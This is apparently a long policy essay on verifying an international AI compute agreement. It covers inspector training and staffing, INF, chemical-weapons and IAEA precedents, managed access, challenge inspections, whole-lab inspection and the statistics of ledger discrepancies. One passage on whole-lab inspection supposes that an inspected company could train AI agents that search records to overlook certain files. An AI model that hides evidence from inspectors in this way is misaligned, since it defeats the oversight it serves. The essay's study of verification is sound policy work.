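New IAEA inspectors arrive with different backgrounds, so they begin with a common course. In 2001, this course lasted ten weeks and covered nuclear accounting, seals, cameras and instruments for measuring nuclear material. Trainees then practised at a reactor, where they audited the records, checked fuel and wrote up their findings as in a normal inspection. They went on their first real inspections with experienced colleagues and took further courses within a year or two, including some on more complicated plants. A separate course taught them to notice and remember details of buildings and equipment that didn't fit a state's declaration.

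By 2010, the IAEA's introductory course for inspectors took three months, according to *Training the IAEA Inspectors* (IAEA Bulletin, 2010). Thirteen recruits took written and oral tests and finished with an inspection exercise at a working nuclear power plant. One, who had been a safety engineer for 20 years, said he had still learnt much about the legal and technical side of inspections.

The OPCW puts more weight on certificates for particular tasks. In the year to mid-2025, 11 new inspectors completed their initial training and certification for both routine and challenge inspections. Analytical chemists must renew their certificates to remain operational. In an exercise with real chemical warfare agents, other inspectors practised collecting samples and documenting who had handled them. Inspectors also took role-playing courses in interviewing and negotiation, with 18 attending the negotiation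 training.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has to train people without real inspections because its treaty isn't in force. It relies on experts nominated by states and on large exercises. In 2014, it spent five weeks in Jordan searching nearly 1,000 square kilometres for evidence of a nuclear test by a fictional country. An AI inspectorate would be in the same position before its treaty took effect, but it could practise much more cheaply in a rented data centre.

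### A twelve-week course for data centres

A course of about the same length as the IAEA's would give new AI inspectors 60 working days. The following division is illustrative.

| Subject | Days | What trainees have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4 | work near high-voltage equipment, liquid cooling and gas fire-extinguishing systems |
| Treaty rights and managed access | 8 | negotiate entry to a room without seeing trade secrets |
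| Chip identification | 8 | tell chip types apart, test secret keys and find replica servers |
| Seals, cameras and meters | 8 | install equipment and recognise signs of tampering |
| Evidence handling | 4 | photograph, label and seal items, and record who has held them |
| Ledger audit | 10 | calculate chip balances and trace missing serial numbers |
| Taps and re-execution | 5 | run a check and decide when to call a specialist |
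| Interviews | 3 | compare a staff member's account with the records |
| Final exercise | 10 | inspect a working data centre and write the report |

Every inspector, including the machine-learning engineers, would take the whole course so that a small team could continue if one member fell ill. Specialists would then train in their own field. Each certificate could expire after two years, or sooner if a new type of chip came into use.

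In the final exercise, trainers would plant discrepancies for the trainees to find. They could replace ten servers with replicas, record 480 chips in a delivery of 500, or run a power cable around a meter. An employee could give an account that contradicts the delivery notes. Some discrepancies should have innocent explanations, such as a typing error, so trainees also learn not to accuse an operator too quickly.

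The exercise needs enough discrepancies to distinguish good trainees from weak ones who get lucky. Suppose trainers plant ten, and trainees have to find nine to pass. If each discrepancy is an independent test, a trainee who notices 95% of discrepancies passes 91% of the time, and one who notices only 70% still passes 15% of the time. With 20 discrepancies and a pass mark of 18, the better trainee passes 92% of the time and the weaker one only 4%.

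Surprise tests at real sites would show whether inspectors stay alert after years of finding nothing. But an operator caught hiding 80 chips might claim they were part of a test. To make such claims checkable, the inspectorate could give both governments a cryptographic commitment to the list of planted items before the test. When the inspectorate later reveals the list, the governments can check whether the 80 chips are on it.

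### How many inspectors?

A post staffed round the clock needs someone there for 8,760 hours a year. A person who works eight hours a day on 220 days, after holidays, illness and training, provides 1,760 hours. One post therefore takes 8,760 ÷ 1,760, or about five people. The number of inspectors is

sites × inspecting parties × posts per party × people per post.

For 50 sites where the United States and China each keep two posts, this gives 50 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 1,000. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

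| Arrangement | Inspectors |
|---|---|
| Two posts for each of two parties at 50 sites, day and night | 1,000 |
| The same, but only the foreign party keeps posts at each site | 500 |
| The original posts, staffed for eight hours a day | about 330 |
| The original posts, at 200 sites | 4,000 |
| The original posts, but each inspector spends only 100 days a year at a site | about 2,200 |
| No permanent posts; six people visit each of 50 sites for three days a month | about 110 |

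The bottom two rows use the travel schedule of IAEA inspectors, who spend around 100 days a year on duty trips. Permanent posts therefore need half as many people if the inspectors live near the site. Reliable meters and cameras could reduce staffing further by replacing the night shift or all permanent posts.

The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021 and the OPCW has about 100, so an inspectorate of 1,000 would be more than twice as large as both together. It would need more people mainly because it would station inspectors permanently at sites, with 20 at each. The IAEA can cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, nearly five for each inspector, because its staff visit most of them only occasionally. The INF Treaty is a closer comparison, since the United States had 30 inspectors at Votkinsk under it.

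Whether inspectors could do all the checks depends on the number of checks and the time each takes, as well as the number of posts. Fifty data centres with 6,250 seals each would have 312,500 seals, about 11 times as many as the IAEA verified in 2021. At two minutes per seal, six people with handheld readers could check them all once in a year.

Examining chips would take much longer. Detecting 80 fakes requires a sample of 4,000 chips. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector a year, the 20 inspectors at each site could examine only five such samples a year, even if they did nothing else. Monthly samples would require 48 inspectors per site, or 2,400 across 50 sites. Faster ways of testing chips would therefore save more staff than almost any change to the shifts.

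Inspectors also need colleagues at headquarters. In 2001, about half of the roughly 600 people in the IAEA's safeguards department were approved as inspectors, and the rest included technical and support staff. At the same ratio, 1,000 inspectors would need a total staff of about 2,000, although two governments that already employ analysts, lawyers and interpreters could hire fewer people.

Training could delay the start more than recruitment would. In classes of 13, the size of the IAEA's 2010 course, 1,000 recruits would need 77 courses. A team of trainers could hold four twelve-week courses a year, so training everyone within a year would take about 20 teams. Few people have taught this kind of work, but because the OPCW limits staff to seven years of service, there are former team leaders who could teach evidence handling and managed access.

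## Deploying inspectors: first count, routine visits, permanent posts and challenge inspections

The INF Treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, sets a time limit for almost every step of a visit. Two rivals wrote it to inspect each other, so it is a good starting point for AI inspections. Suppose an American team used the same procedure at a Chinese data centre with 100,000 H100s.

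### From notice to report

The Americans announce when they will arrive and who is coming, but not which site they will inspect. INF inspectors on a first count named the site between four and 48 hours after landing, and the hosts then had nine hours to get them there. A missile base is hard to hide in nine hours, but an operator can stop a training run in seconds and load ten servers into a van in an afternoon. An operator with 100,000 H100s could even finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, which takes seven hours, before the inspectors reached the site. The visit is therefore useful mainly for checking the seals, meters and records that cover the preceding weeks.

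Before the team leaves the airport, Chinese escorts examine its equipment while the inspectors watch. The escorts keep anything unrelated to the inspection until the team flies home. Between visits, the equipment stays in tamper-proof containers in a storeroom that opens only when both sides are present. These rules were designed for tape measures, scales and radiation detectors. The hosts would also want to dismantle a random sample of the laptops and power probes, as with the rack meters.

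At the site, the hosts have one hour for safety instructions and a briefing. INF escorts told the team leader how many missiles and launchers were present, and supplied a diagram of their locations. A data centre's operator would supply its part of the chip register, a floor plan, and a list of power supplies, network cables and loading bays. Nobody should then move chips between halls until the count is over.

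An INF team on such a visit had at most ten members, at least two of whom spoke the hosts' language, and it could split into groups of two or more. Five pairs of inspectors, each checking one server a minute, would take about 42 hours to go through 12,500 servers. INF inspectors had 24 hours, or 32 if the escorts agreed, so a first count of this size would need a bigger team or more time.

The inspectors also have to look for chips that aren't on the list. START, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, gave inspectors the right to confirm the declared numbers and the absence of any other items the treaty covered, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles*. At the data centre, the team would search storerooms and follow cables that aren't on the floor plan, then test a random sample of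 the chips.

The MIRI draft lets American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers, and the researcher's own government may supervise. A supervisor can stop a foreign official from threatening or recruiting the researcher, but few researchers would report missing chips in front of one. Inspectors could ask many employees the same routine questions, such as when a certain rack last moved, so that a revealing answer doesn't single anyone out.

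Both sides then agree on a record. On most visits, INF inspectors weren't allowed to use cameras themselves. The escort used the inspectors' instant camera to take the pictures they requested, with one print for each side. A member of each side signed every measurement. The team had four hours to complete its report at the site.

Suppose ten servers are missing and the operator says they are away for repair. The team asks for the repair company's receipt. If nobody can find it, the team reports the serial numbers, the operator's explanation and any photographs, but doesn't decide whether there has been a violation. Unresolved questions from the missile factory at Votkinsk went to the two governments and then to a joint commission in Geneva, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

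### Managed access in a data centre

Hosts will want to keep some things from inspectors, such as customers' names, the network's layout and anything military. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the hosts of a challenge inspection may cover equipment, clear papers from desks, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. If they refuse access to something, they must make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that they are complying.

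The operator could cover a rack of servers with a screen whose slots show only the serial numbers. For a locked military room, it could let one inspector look in from the door, or it could switch off the electricity while the team watches the meter. The MIRI draft allows sensitive sites to have more automatic monitoring and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas, although Scher and colleagues warn that other parties may find this unfair.

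If an operator could close any room to inspectors, it could put all its hidden chips there. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could look inside a building, vehicle or container only if it was large enough to hold a banned missile or its equipment. Chips are too small for a size rule to work, but the parties could use a room's power supply instead. Two servers with 16 H100s between them draw about 20 kilowatts. Inspectors could have the right to enter any room with a larger supply, and have to accept a reading from outside for the rest. This rule would miss chips in storage, but those can't be used for training until they are plugged in.

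### Four kinds of deployment

Most of these steps are the same for every visit, but visits differ in who chooses the place, how much warning the hosts get and how long the inspectors stay.

| Deployment | Purpose | Place and time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First count | test the first chip register | every declared site, in the months after the treaty takes effect | owners can hide chips beforehand |
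| Routine visit | check for changes since the last visit | a declared site that the inspectors choose at short notice | inspectors don't see what happens between visits |
| Permanent post | watch a site day and night | a fixed list of important sites | needs many people and covers only those sites |
| Challenge inspection | investigate a suspicion | any suspicious place, declared or not | somebody has to make an accusation |

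The first count is the biggest single effort. START required the parties to update their declarations by day 30 after the treaty took effect and allowed 120 days for the count, from day 45 to day 165 (Federation of American Scientists). The United States trained 20 teams for the first INF count (Federation of American Scientists). The INF treaty covered 1,752 Soviet and 689 American missiles (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*), fewer in total than the servers in a single large data centre.

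Inspectors should visit several sites at once, because an owner could otherwise move the same servers from one count to the next. The INF Treaty allowed each side up to ten first-count inspections at a time. Scher and colleagues would also send people to the largest data centres on the first day, before anyone has counted the chips, to stop owners from removing them.

After the first count, routine visits deter small thefts and let inspectors check the equipment that monitors the site between visits. They work best at irregular intervals, because an operator who might be inspected again the next day has to keep its records in order all the time. If inspectors always come on the first Monday of the month, the operator can use the weeks in between to break the rules.

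### The posts at Votkinsk and in Utah

The INF Treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one factory in the other's country, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains why the Americans wanted a post at the Votkinsk factory. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which the Soviet Union was still assembling there. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars, so an SS-20 could have left the factory in an SS-25 canister. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25.

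The Americans could not enter the plant. They watched the gates, patrolled the perimeter, and weighed and measured railcars large enough to hold a banned missile. An X-ray machine called CargoScan then measured the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could also pick a canister and have the Soviets open it. If 80 canisters had left in a year and four had contained SS-20s, eight random openings would have had a 35% chance of revealing at least one of them, even without the X-rays.

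In Utah, Soviet inspectors watched a plant that until 1987 had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. They could stop, measure and weigh every vehicle above a certain size as it left. The United States accepted this post for reciprocity.

The worst dispute was about CargoScan. In March 1990, a missile left Votkinsk while the two sides disagreed about whether the machine was ready (The Moscow Times, *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*). They then agreed on technical changes that met the Soviet objections without making the machine less useful for the treaty. CargoScan was running by the end of the month (Federation of American Scientists), almost 21 months after the inspectors arrived.

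A large data centre might need thousands of disputed devices instead of one, so its operator and the inspectors need to know what happens until a dispute is settled. The MIRI draft requires unverifiable chips to stay switched off, which is safer than the arrangement at Votkinsk and gives the operator a reason to settle the dispute quickly.

The inspectors could take leisure trips of up to 50 kilometres, but only with permission, and with an escort if the hosts wanted one. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that some inspectors made lasting friends among their hosts and that there were marriages. Good relations help settle small problems, but they are also a reason to rotate inspectors.

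The posts closed on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). They show that two hostile powers can tolerate each other's inspectors at a sensitive site for nearly 13 years, but they covered only one factory in each country. The United States left the treaty in 2019 because of an alleged Russian violation that began after the posts had closed.

### What a data centre shares with a factory gate

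A data centre, like a missile factory, has a limited number of exits, and inspectors can watch all of them day and night. If every chip that leaves passes a scanner and appears in the register, the next chip balance should show few discrepancies. Unlike at a missile factory, though, inspectors have to search people as well as lorries, and check deliveries in case an operator brings in undeclared chips. A site with 100,000 chips also replaces more than one a day, so inspectors would regularly have to let chips through.

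The more serious difference is that a banned missile had to leave the factory before an army could use it, whereas the forbidden training happens inside the data centre. The finished model may leave without passing the gate. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second can send in 80 seconds and a pocket-sized disk can hold.

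Inspectors at the gate can therefore protect the chip register, but they help little with the use record. Scher and colleagues accept that power, heat and network traffic measured from outside give only some clues. They want continuous verification inside. As a precedent, they point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two resident inspectors at every American commercial nuclear power plant. Those inspectors work for the plant's own government, however. Votkinsk, where inspectors had to stay outside, is a closer precedent for foreign inspectors.

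### Access under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft requires states to make declared sites accessible to inspectors. For example, it suggests that teams should be able to reach each site within 12 hours from at least one airport with scheduled international flights. The treaty would have to regulate how much notice hosts receive separately, because this rule only limits travel time. Twelve hours is also too slow to catch a run in progress at a big site. The rule is more useful for preventing a state from putting its chips where inspectors can hardly ever visit.

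A state must not spread its chips over more sites than inspectors can monitor. If the technical body asks, the state must move them into fewer declared sites. Most large data centres could stay where they are and add monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100s would have to move their chips but could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Consolidating from 200 sites to 50 cuts the number of permanent posts by three-quarters, which saves a lot of staff. Scher and colleagues add that chips in a few known places are easier to disable if their owner breaks the agreement. Some governments will see this as a threat and prefer to spread their chips out in case of an attack, so they might resist consolidation even if they have no plans to train in secret.

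Under the strictest access rule, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Either inspector can refuse or demand changes. The technical body can approve a set of small changes in advance, so developers don't need permission for every adjustment. It can also ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

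Requiring two signatures protects each power if the other's inspector is too lenient. But the draft sets no deadline for a decision, so an inspector could block a harmless run by not answering. Requiring written reasons from any inspector who hasn't decided within, say, ten working days would make this harder without forcing anyone to approve a run they don't understand.

### Rival inspectors inside AI companies

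All these arrangements focus on chips and the buildings that house them. Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose sending inspectors into the AI companies as well, which they call whole-lab inspection. The two researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and published their proposal, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, in the magazine AI Frontiers in August.

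The United States and China would each have inspectors working inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres and question staff. They could also read internal messages, work logs, program code and records of how the company uses its chips, but could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja compare this to seeing what a company's head of information security sees, without the power to operate its systems.

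Choussat and Khoja mainly argue that governments could start without waiting for tamper-proof chips or network taps. They say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, and save logs of experiments and of the jobs that run on their chips, so inspectors would mostly need permission to read these records. Inspectors could also enforce rules that are hard to check from outside, such as a ban on AI systems that conduct AI research by themselves, or a limit on the skills that post-training may improve. Choussat and Khoja think such inspections could sustain a slowdown for many years while engineers develop better equipment.

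To check a compute limit, inspectors could begin with the jobs that use the most computation. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation. As a single job, it would be among the largest at most companies. A dishonest company could split it into 700 jobs of 1,000 chip-hours each, but every job after the first would have to start from parameters saved by an earlier one. An inspector who can read the code and follow the saved files has a good chance of noticing that the jobs are connected.

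That assumes the logs are complete. The company's own systems produce them, and a government that orders a company to cheat could also order it to falsify them. Inspectors on site can compare the logs with what they see and hear, but they could check them much better if they also had data from meters and taps that the company doesn't control. Whole-lab inspection is therefore a quick way to start, but the equipment is still needed.

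Inspections raise an obvious concern about espionage, since inspectors would be reading a rival's most valuable code. Choussat and Khoja argue that inspections would add less to this risk than it seems, because states can already steal these secrets easily. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and spies can bribe staff or break into networks.

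This is a fair point about general ideas, which spread quickly. It is less convincing about complete code and the details of thousands of experiments, because inspectors allowed to read everything would learn more than spies who manage to steal some of it. The country that is ahead would also lose more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up America's lead and could leak sensitive information, but they think it is worth it. Admitting the losses and arguing that they are justified seems a more honest defence of whole-lab inspection too. During a pause, stolen training methods would be less useful because nobody could apply them at full scale, but they would become valuable again if the agreement collapsed.

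Choussat and Khoja also cite the American and Russian inspectors who entered each other's bases and counted warheads. But inspectors learn much less by counting than by reading. INF inspectors at a missile base could look at and measure a missile from outside but had no right to see its design. The MIRI draft goes further than the INF Treaty but not as far as whole-lab inspection. It suggests placing American and Chinese auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI research companies.

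Classified projects are a harder problem because military and intelligence agencies would be reluctant to give up an advantage, and inspectors can't ask to enter a laboratory they don't know exists. Choussat and Khoja would rely on the usual search for undeclared chips, using sales records, satellite images and electricity data. This could expose a secret project on the scale of a leading AI company, but probably not a small one.

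Choussat and Khoja suggest that if a government refused access, its rival could still slow it down through export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Such threats might persuade a government to admit inspectors. But Choussat and Khoja also warn that retaliatory sabotage could grow into a wider conflict, which is one of the dangers that inspections are supposed to reduce.

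Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. One inspector for every 25 of them would mean 200 inspectors, nearly all with the frontier expertise that inspectorates will find hardest to hire. Choussat and Khoja would let AI agents search the records for possible violations and pass them to people for review, which could save a great deal of reading. However, they suggest that the agents might belong to the company under inspection, which could train them to overlook certain files. An outside agent would be more independent, but it could also be used to collect the company's secrets very efficiently. It should run on a sealed machine at the company and report only the entries that an inspector needs to see.

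### Challenge inspections: who can say no?

A challenge inspection is for places that aren't on any list, such as a warehouse with an unexplained power line. The MIRI draft takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention but changes the rules considerably.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start one | any member state | any party can ask; the Executive Council can also propose one |
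| Decision | the visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object within 12 hours | the council must agree by consensus |
| Vote for the accused state | no | yes, if it sits on the council |
| Access to the site | within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country | within 24 hours of the council's decision |
| Checks on people leaving | no personal searches | yes, along with vehicles |
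| Inspectors | from a list that the host has already accepted | approved by both the accuser and the host |
| Yearly limit | none | 20 in each party's territory |

Once the council has agreed, the MIRI draft suits chips better than the chemical convention does. Under the convention, an operator with 108 hours could dismantle a small cluster, and staff could carry the chips out in their bags because inspectors aren't allowed to search them. The draft gives the operator 24 hours, during which officials from another party can watch the site and search everyone who leaves.

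But the consensus rule lets an accused council member block the visit, because nothing in Article III or Article X excludes a member from voting on its own case. The United States and China could each protect a friendly state in the same way.

States outside the council have no veto, but they may still be able to delay a visit, because the inspected state has to approve the team. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent last-minute arguments. The draft doesn't say whether a state can withdraw its approval after a request. It should rule this out, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

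The veto matters only for hidden sites, because inspectors have a continuous right of access to declared ones. At a hidden site, even a short delay may be enough to finish a training run. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s needs only 29 days for a run of 10^24 FLOP. The accuser can ask for an explanation, which the other side must give within five days, and can keep collecting intelligence. The draft also allows parties with credible evidence to impose sanctions and, as a last resort, to sabotage or attack the site. Blocking a visit would therefore be risky even for a country with nothing to hide, and an inspection would be safer for both powers.

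The yearly limit of 20 offers a possible solution. Each power could have the right to inspect 20 places of its choice in the other's territory each year, without a vote or stated reasons. Managed access would protect military secrets unrelated to AI. Both governments would have to accept some visits meant for spying, but with only 20 a year, neither could use many that way without giving up the chance to follow real suspicions.

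### Why states don't ask, and how automatic triggers could help

The right to request a challenge inspection may go unused even if nobody can veto it, as the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention has. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out the problem of suspects with powerful protectors, but states have other reasons not to accuse. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and it can expect an accusation in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the suspect can claim to have proved its innocence. In a dispute between the United States and China, each would also consider trade and Taiwan.

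Automatic triggers are meant to allow a visit without an accusation. The parties would agree in advance that certain readings lead to a visit, such as a meter that sends no data for six hours, 80 chips missing from a balance, or an undeclared building that draws a steady megawatt without explanation.

The triggers would work best at declared sites, where the data are good. A secret site has no agreed meters, so the inspectorate would have to rely on electricity records, export data and satellite images, some of them supplied by the government under suspicion. An operator who knew that the limit was one megawatt could also stay just below it.

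False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose the inspectorate monitors 1,000 large electricity users in a country and wrongly flags 1% of them each month. Visiting every flagged site would mean 120 unnecessary visits a year, six times the MIRI draft's limit of 20. To keep half of those 20 visits for other suspicions, the inspectorate could have only ten false alarms a year, or one in every 1,200 monthly checks. Analysts could meet that rate more easily if they first asked the operator for an explanation and sent a team only when the answer didn't fit the records, but this would give a guilty operator some warning.

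The inspectorate could also mix the triggered visits with random ones without revealing which were which. A visit would then not amount to an accusation, and an operator with something to hide couldn't tell from a visit whether a reading had exposed it.

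## Judging compliance fairly from the ledger

Inspectors who visit a data centre after an automatic trigger may confirm that 80 H100s are missing. They know the serial numbers, but not whether a clerk forgot to record a transfer, a thief sold the chips or the government moved them to a secret site. Somebody has to decide how to interpret the gap and how to respond. Technical studies often don't address this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements on how to detect and prevent violations, but not on who settles disputes and punishes offenders.

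### From a discrepancy to a finding

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a state that receives a complaint from another state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter limit because digital developments spread quickly. If the complaining state isn't satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the Executive Council for help. The council can then have the technical body collect documents, hold closed meetings of experts and recommend a solution.

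This procedure starts with one government complaining about another, which is disproportionate for a problem as minor as a lost delivery note. The inspectorate could deal with the operator first and involve governments only if something remains unexplained. The table applies this approach to the 80 missing chips. The deadline for the operator's reply comes from the MIRI draft, and the other deadlines are illustrative.

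| Step | Who acts | By day | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | ledger software | 0 | the chip balance comes out 80 short |
| Query | inspectorate | 1 | it sends the operator the 80 serial numbers |
| Explanation | operator | 6 | it replies that ten servers are away for repair |
| Further inspection | inspectors | 10 | they find six of the servers at the repair company |
| Technical conclusion | the inspectorate's experts | 14 | 32 chips remain unexplained |
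| Political decision | the states | 21 | they accept the loss, or demand stricter monitoring |

The explanation should resolve most flags. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers describes a similar order as promising for checking compliance with restrictions on AI research, with software reviewing first and people looking only when necessary.

Taking three weeks to close a query is acceptable for 80 chips, which could complete only about 6% of a banned training run in that time. It is far too long for a site with 100,000 H100s, which could complete the whole run in seven hours. Chips whose use is in doubt should therefore stay off until the inspectorate closes the query, as the MIRI draft already requires for chips that inspectors can't verify. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a reliable last resort, because someone can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

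Switching chips off shouldn't count as a punishment or a finding of guilt. But if an H100 rents for $2 an hour, keeping 1,000 of them off for three weeks costs about $1 million. The inspectorate should compensate the owner if a fault in its own meter caused the shutdown.

### The inspectors' report and the states' verdict

The inspectors' report should contain what they counted, how they counted it, how large the error could be and what the operator replied. If they report that they couldn't find 32 chips, the operator can dispute that with evidence. Deciding whether the government is training AI in secret also requires intelligence and judgements about its motives, and inspectors are no better placed than anyone else to make those judgements. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* separates evidence from judgement in a similar way for network taps. The taps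 supply raw evidence, which others use later to check whether the declarations were correct and whether the work was allowed.

The IAEA also separates these roles. Its Director-General reports the facts, and its Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, judges compliance. In November 2003, the Director-General reported that Iran had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and activities. The Board didn't formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, because governments spent almost two years negotiating over the verdict.

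In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council decides whether a state has broken the agreement. It can then order more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. But the United States and China could each veto a verdict against themselves. If the accuser then acted without the council, as the draft allows, other governments would have to choose sides without an agreed account of what happened.

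The technical body should therefore send its factual report to every party, without a vote on its contents. If a state then sabotages a data centre, the draft requires it to explain publicly what it attacked, why, and when it will stop. The target can file a complaint about misuse of the right to sabotage.

### The same rules for every party

Every party should count failed jobs, broken chips and operations in the same way. But the same rules can give unequal results if the monitoring equipment was calibrated on only one country's chips. For example, a probe calibrated to recognise training on Nvidia's H200 may give wrong readings on a Huawei chip.

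Inspectors can misjudge one party's compliance if they rely on experience with another party's equipment, and a similar mistake happened with nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground explosions to 150 kilotons. American experts judged the size of Soviet tests partly from experience in Nevada, but the rock under the main Soviet site carried shock waves better, so the same explosion looked larger there. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, which many seismologists doubted. In 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. An AI inspectorate should similarly run jobs of known size on every party's chips to calibrate its measurements before its first report.

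The parties should also fix the margin of error in advance. In 1974, the two governments understood that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year wouldn't count as violations, because nobody can predict an explosion's size exactly. If the parties wait until a real case comes up, each government will want a wider margin for itself than for its rival.

A margin of 1% for everyone would let the owner of ten million chips lose 100,000 without being questioned, while the owner of 10,000 could lose only 100. A fixed number is better for chips, because 80 H100s are equally dangerous wherever they are. For FLOP, a fixed number is harder on owners of large sites, where measurement errors are bigger, but a percentage margin would let those sites hide more training.

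Someone could also try to hide a lot of compute by staying just inside the margin at many sites, but adding up the sites would expose the shortage. If 100 sites are each short by one standard error, none of them looks suspicious by itself. Their combined shortage is 100 times that of one site, but the standard error of the total is only ten times as large, because honest errors would mostly cancel out. The total is therefore short by ten standard errors, far too much for chance. The sites may still share an innocent cause, such as a fault in the same model of meter.

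An operator can't reply properly to a flag without seeing the readings that caused it. The operator should also be able to propose its own test, and inspectors should attach its reply to their report unedited. Inspectors may still have to withhold an informant's name.

Both sides also need to be able to retest the evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state can keep part of every sample that inspectors take. The operator's stored data could serve the same purpose, because each side could repeat a disputed job months later on machines it trusts, as Cankaya proposes. Operators should keep two copies in different buildings, so that one failed disk can't excuse missing data. They should keep both copies for at least 180 days, which covers two reporting periods, and longer if there is a dispute.

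Some states will make many innocent mistakes because they have few trained auditors or keep their records on paper. The IAEA sends advisory missions to states that want to improve their accounting of nuclear material, and an AI inspectorate could lend auditors and supply free software. It could also give these states more time to supply missing paperwork in the first year. It shouldn't allow them more missing chips, because smugglers would then send chips to the country with the worst records.

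### One cap for leaders and latecomers

A uniform cap on new training affects countries unequally. American companies could keep using GPT-6 Astra, while a country without such a model could no longer train one. The leading country can also feel disadvantaged, because it gives up the chance to extend its lead. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that if a large enough lead would bring a lasting advantage, the leading country has no incentive to accept even monitoring.

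One answer would be to give latecomers a higher compute cap, since a model weaker than those already in use would add little danger. But a higher cap couldn't guarantee that their models would be weaker, and it would permit large training runs in which forbidden work would be easier to hide.

Fixed national quotas also cause resentment. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have, and Japan renounced it in 1934. With a single cap, the treaty at least doesn't rank countries.

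Access to existing models would be fairer compensation for latecomers than permission to train new ones. Scher and colleagues suggest offering states access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join. A guarantee would have to prevent Washington from withdrawing the service during a trade dispute. Countries could keep copies of some models in their own monitored data centres, but companies would be reluctant to hand over their most valuable ones.

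### False alarms and missed violations

Even with good records and fair rules, some honest sites will look suspicious. Suppose 500 sites report every 90 days, and the software wrongly flags 1% of honest reports:

500 sites × 4 reports a year × 0.01 = 20 false flags a year

If one site is cheating and the software catches it, only one of the 21 flags is genuine. A government that treated every flag as a violation would be wrong 95% of the time.

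States with many sites will also get more false flags. A state with 200 sites should expect eight a year, and one with five sites should expect one every five years. Ranking states by number of flags would make the larger state look like it cheats often, even if both are honest. Inspectors should instead compare each state's flags with the number expected from an honest state with the same number of sites. For an honest state with 200 sites, 15 or more flags would occur by chance in only about 2% of years.

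The inspectorate can reduce false alarms by flagging only larger discrepancies, but it will then miss more violations. The following table assumes that measurement errors are normally distributed and that a hidden run adds 3.29 standard errors to a site's balance. A run of 10^24 FLOP at a site with 10,000 H100s would add about that much if inspectors can measure the site's FLOP with a standard error of 1%.

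| Honest reports flagged | False flags a year at 500 sites | Chance of missing the hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5% |
| 1% | 20 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 42% |
| 0.01% | one every five years | 67% |

Measuring again reduces both the number of false flags and the chance of missing the hidden run. Suppose inspectors flag 5% of honest reports, then repeat the measurement at the flagged sites with independent equipment and apply the same limit. Only five false flags a year remain, and the chance of missing the hidden run is about 10%, compared with 17% for a single test that gives 20 false flags. However, inspectors have to send about 100 queries a year, and the benefit disappears if the second measurement contains the same error as the first.

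Checking more jobs doesn't remove the need to choose a limit. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) makes this point about AI jobs whose results vary between runs.

The cause of a flag may also remain unclear. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* gives the example of a code that doesn't match the data, which could mean that the operator cheated, a cosmic ray changed one bit in memory, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case. Cheating becomes less risky if inspectors accept every malfunction as an excuse, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every bug as a violation.

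One proposal is to test the system before the treaty takes effect and record what typically causes false alarms. If memory faults caused by cosmic rays spoil three jobs in a million during the tests, an operator with 300 failures in a million can't blame them on such faults. The inspectorate should keep updating these figures, because a dishonest operator might deliberately cause harmless alarms until inspectors stop taking alarms seriously.

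### Who can see what

Inspectors need more detail than the public, and some information should never leave the operator's control. The levels could look like this:

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The public | each state's number of sites, its rounded total of chips, and the number of flags that remain unexplained |
| All parties | exact totals for each state, the code that fixes its register, and the inspectors' factual reports |
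| The inspectorate | addresses, serial numbers, meter readings and operators' explanations |
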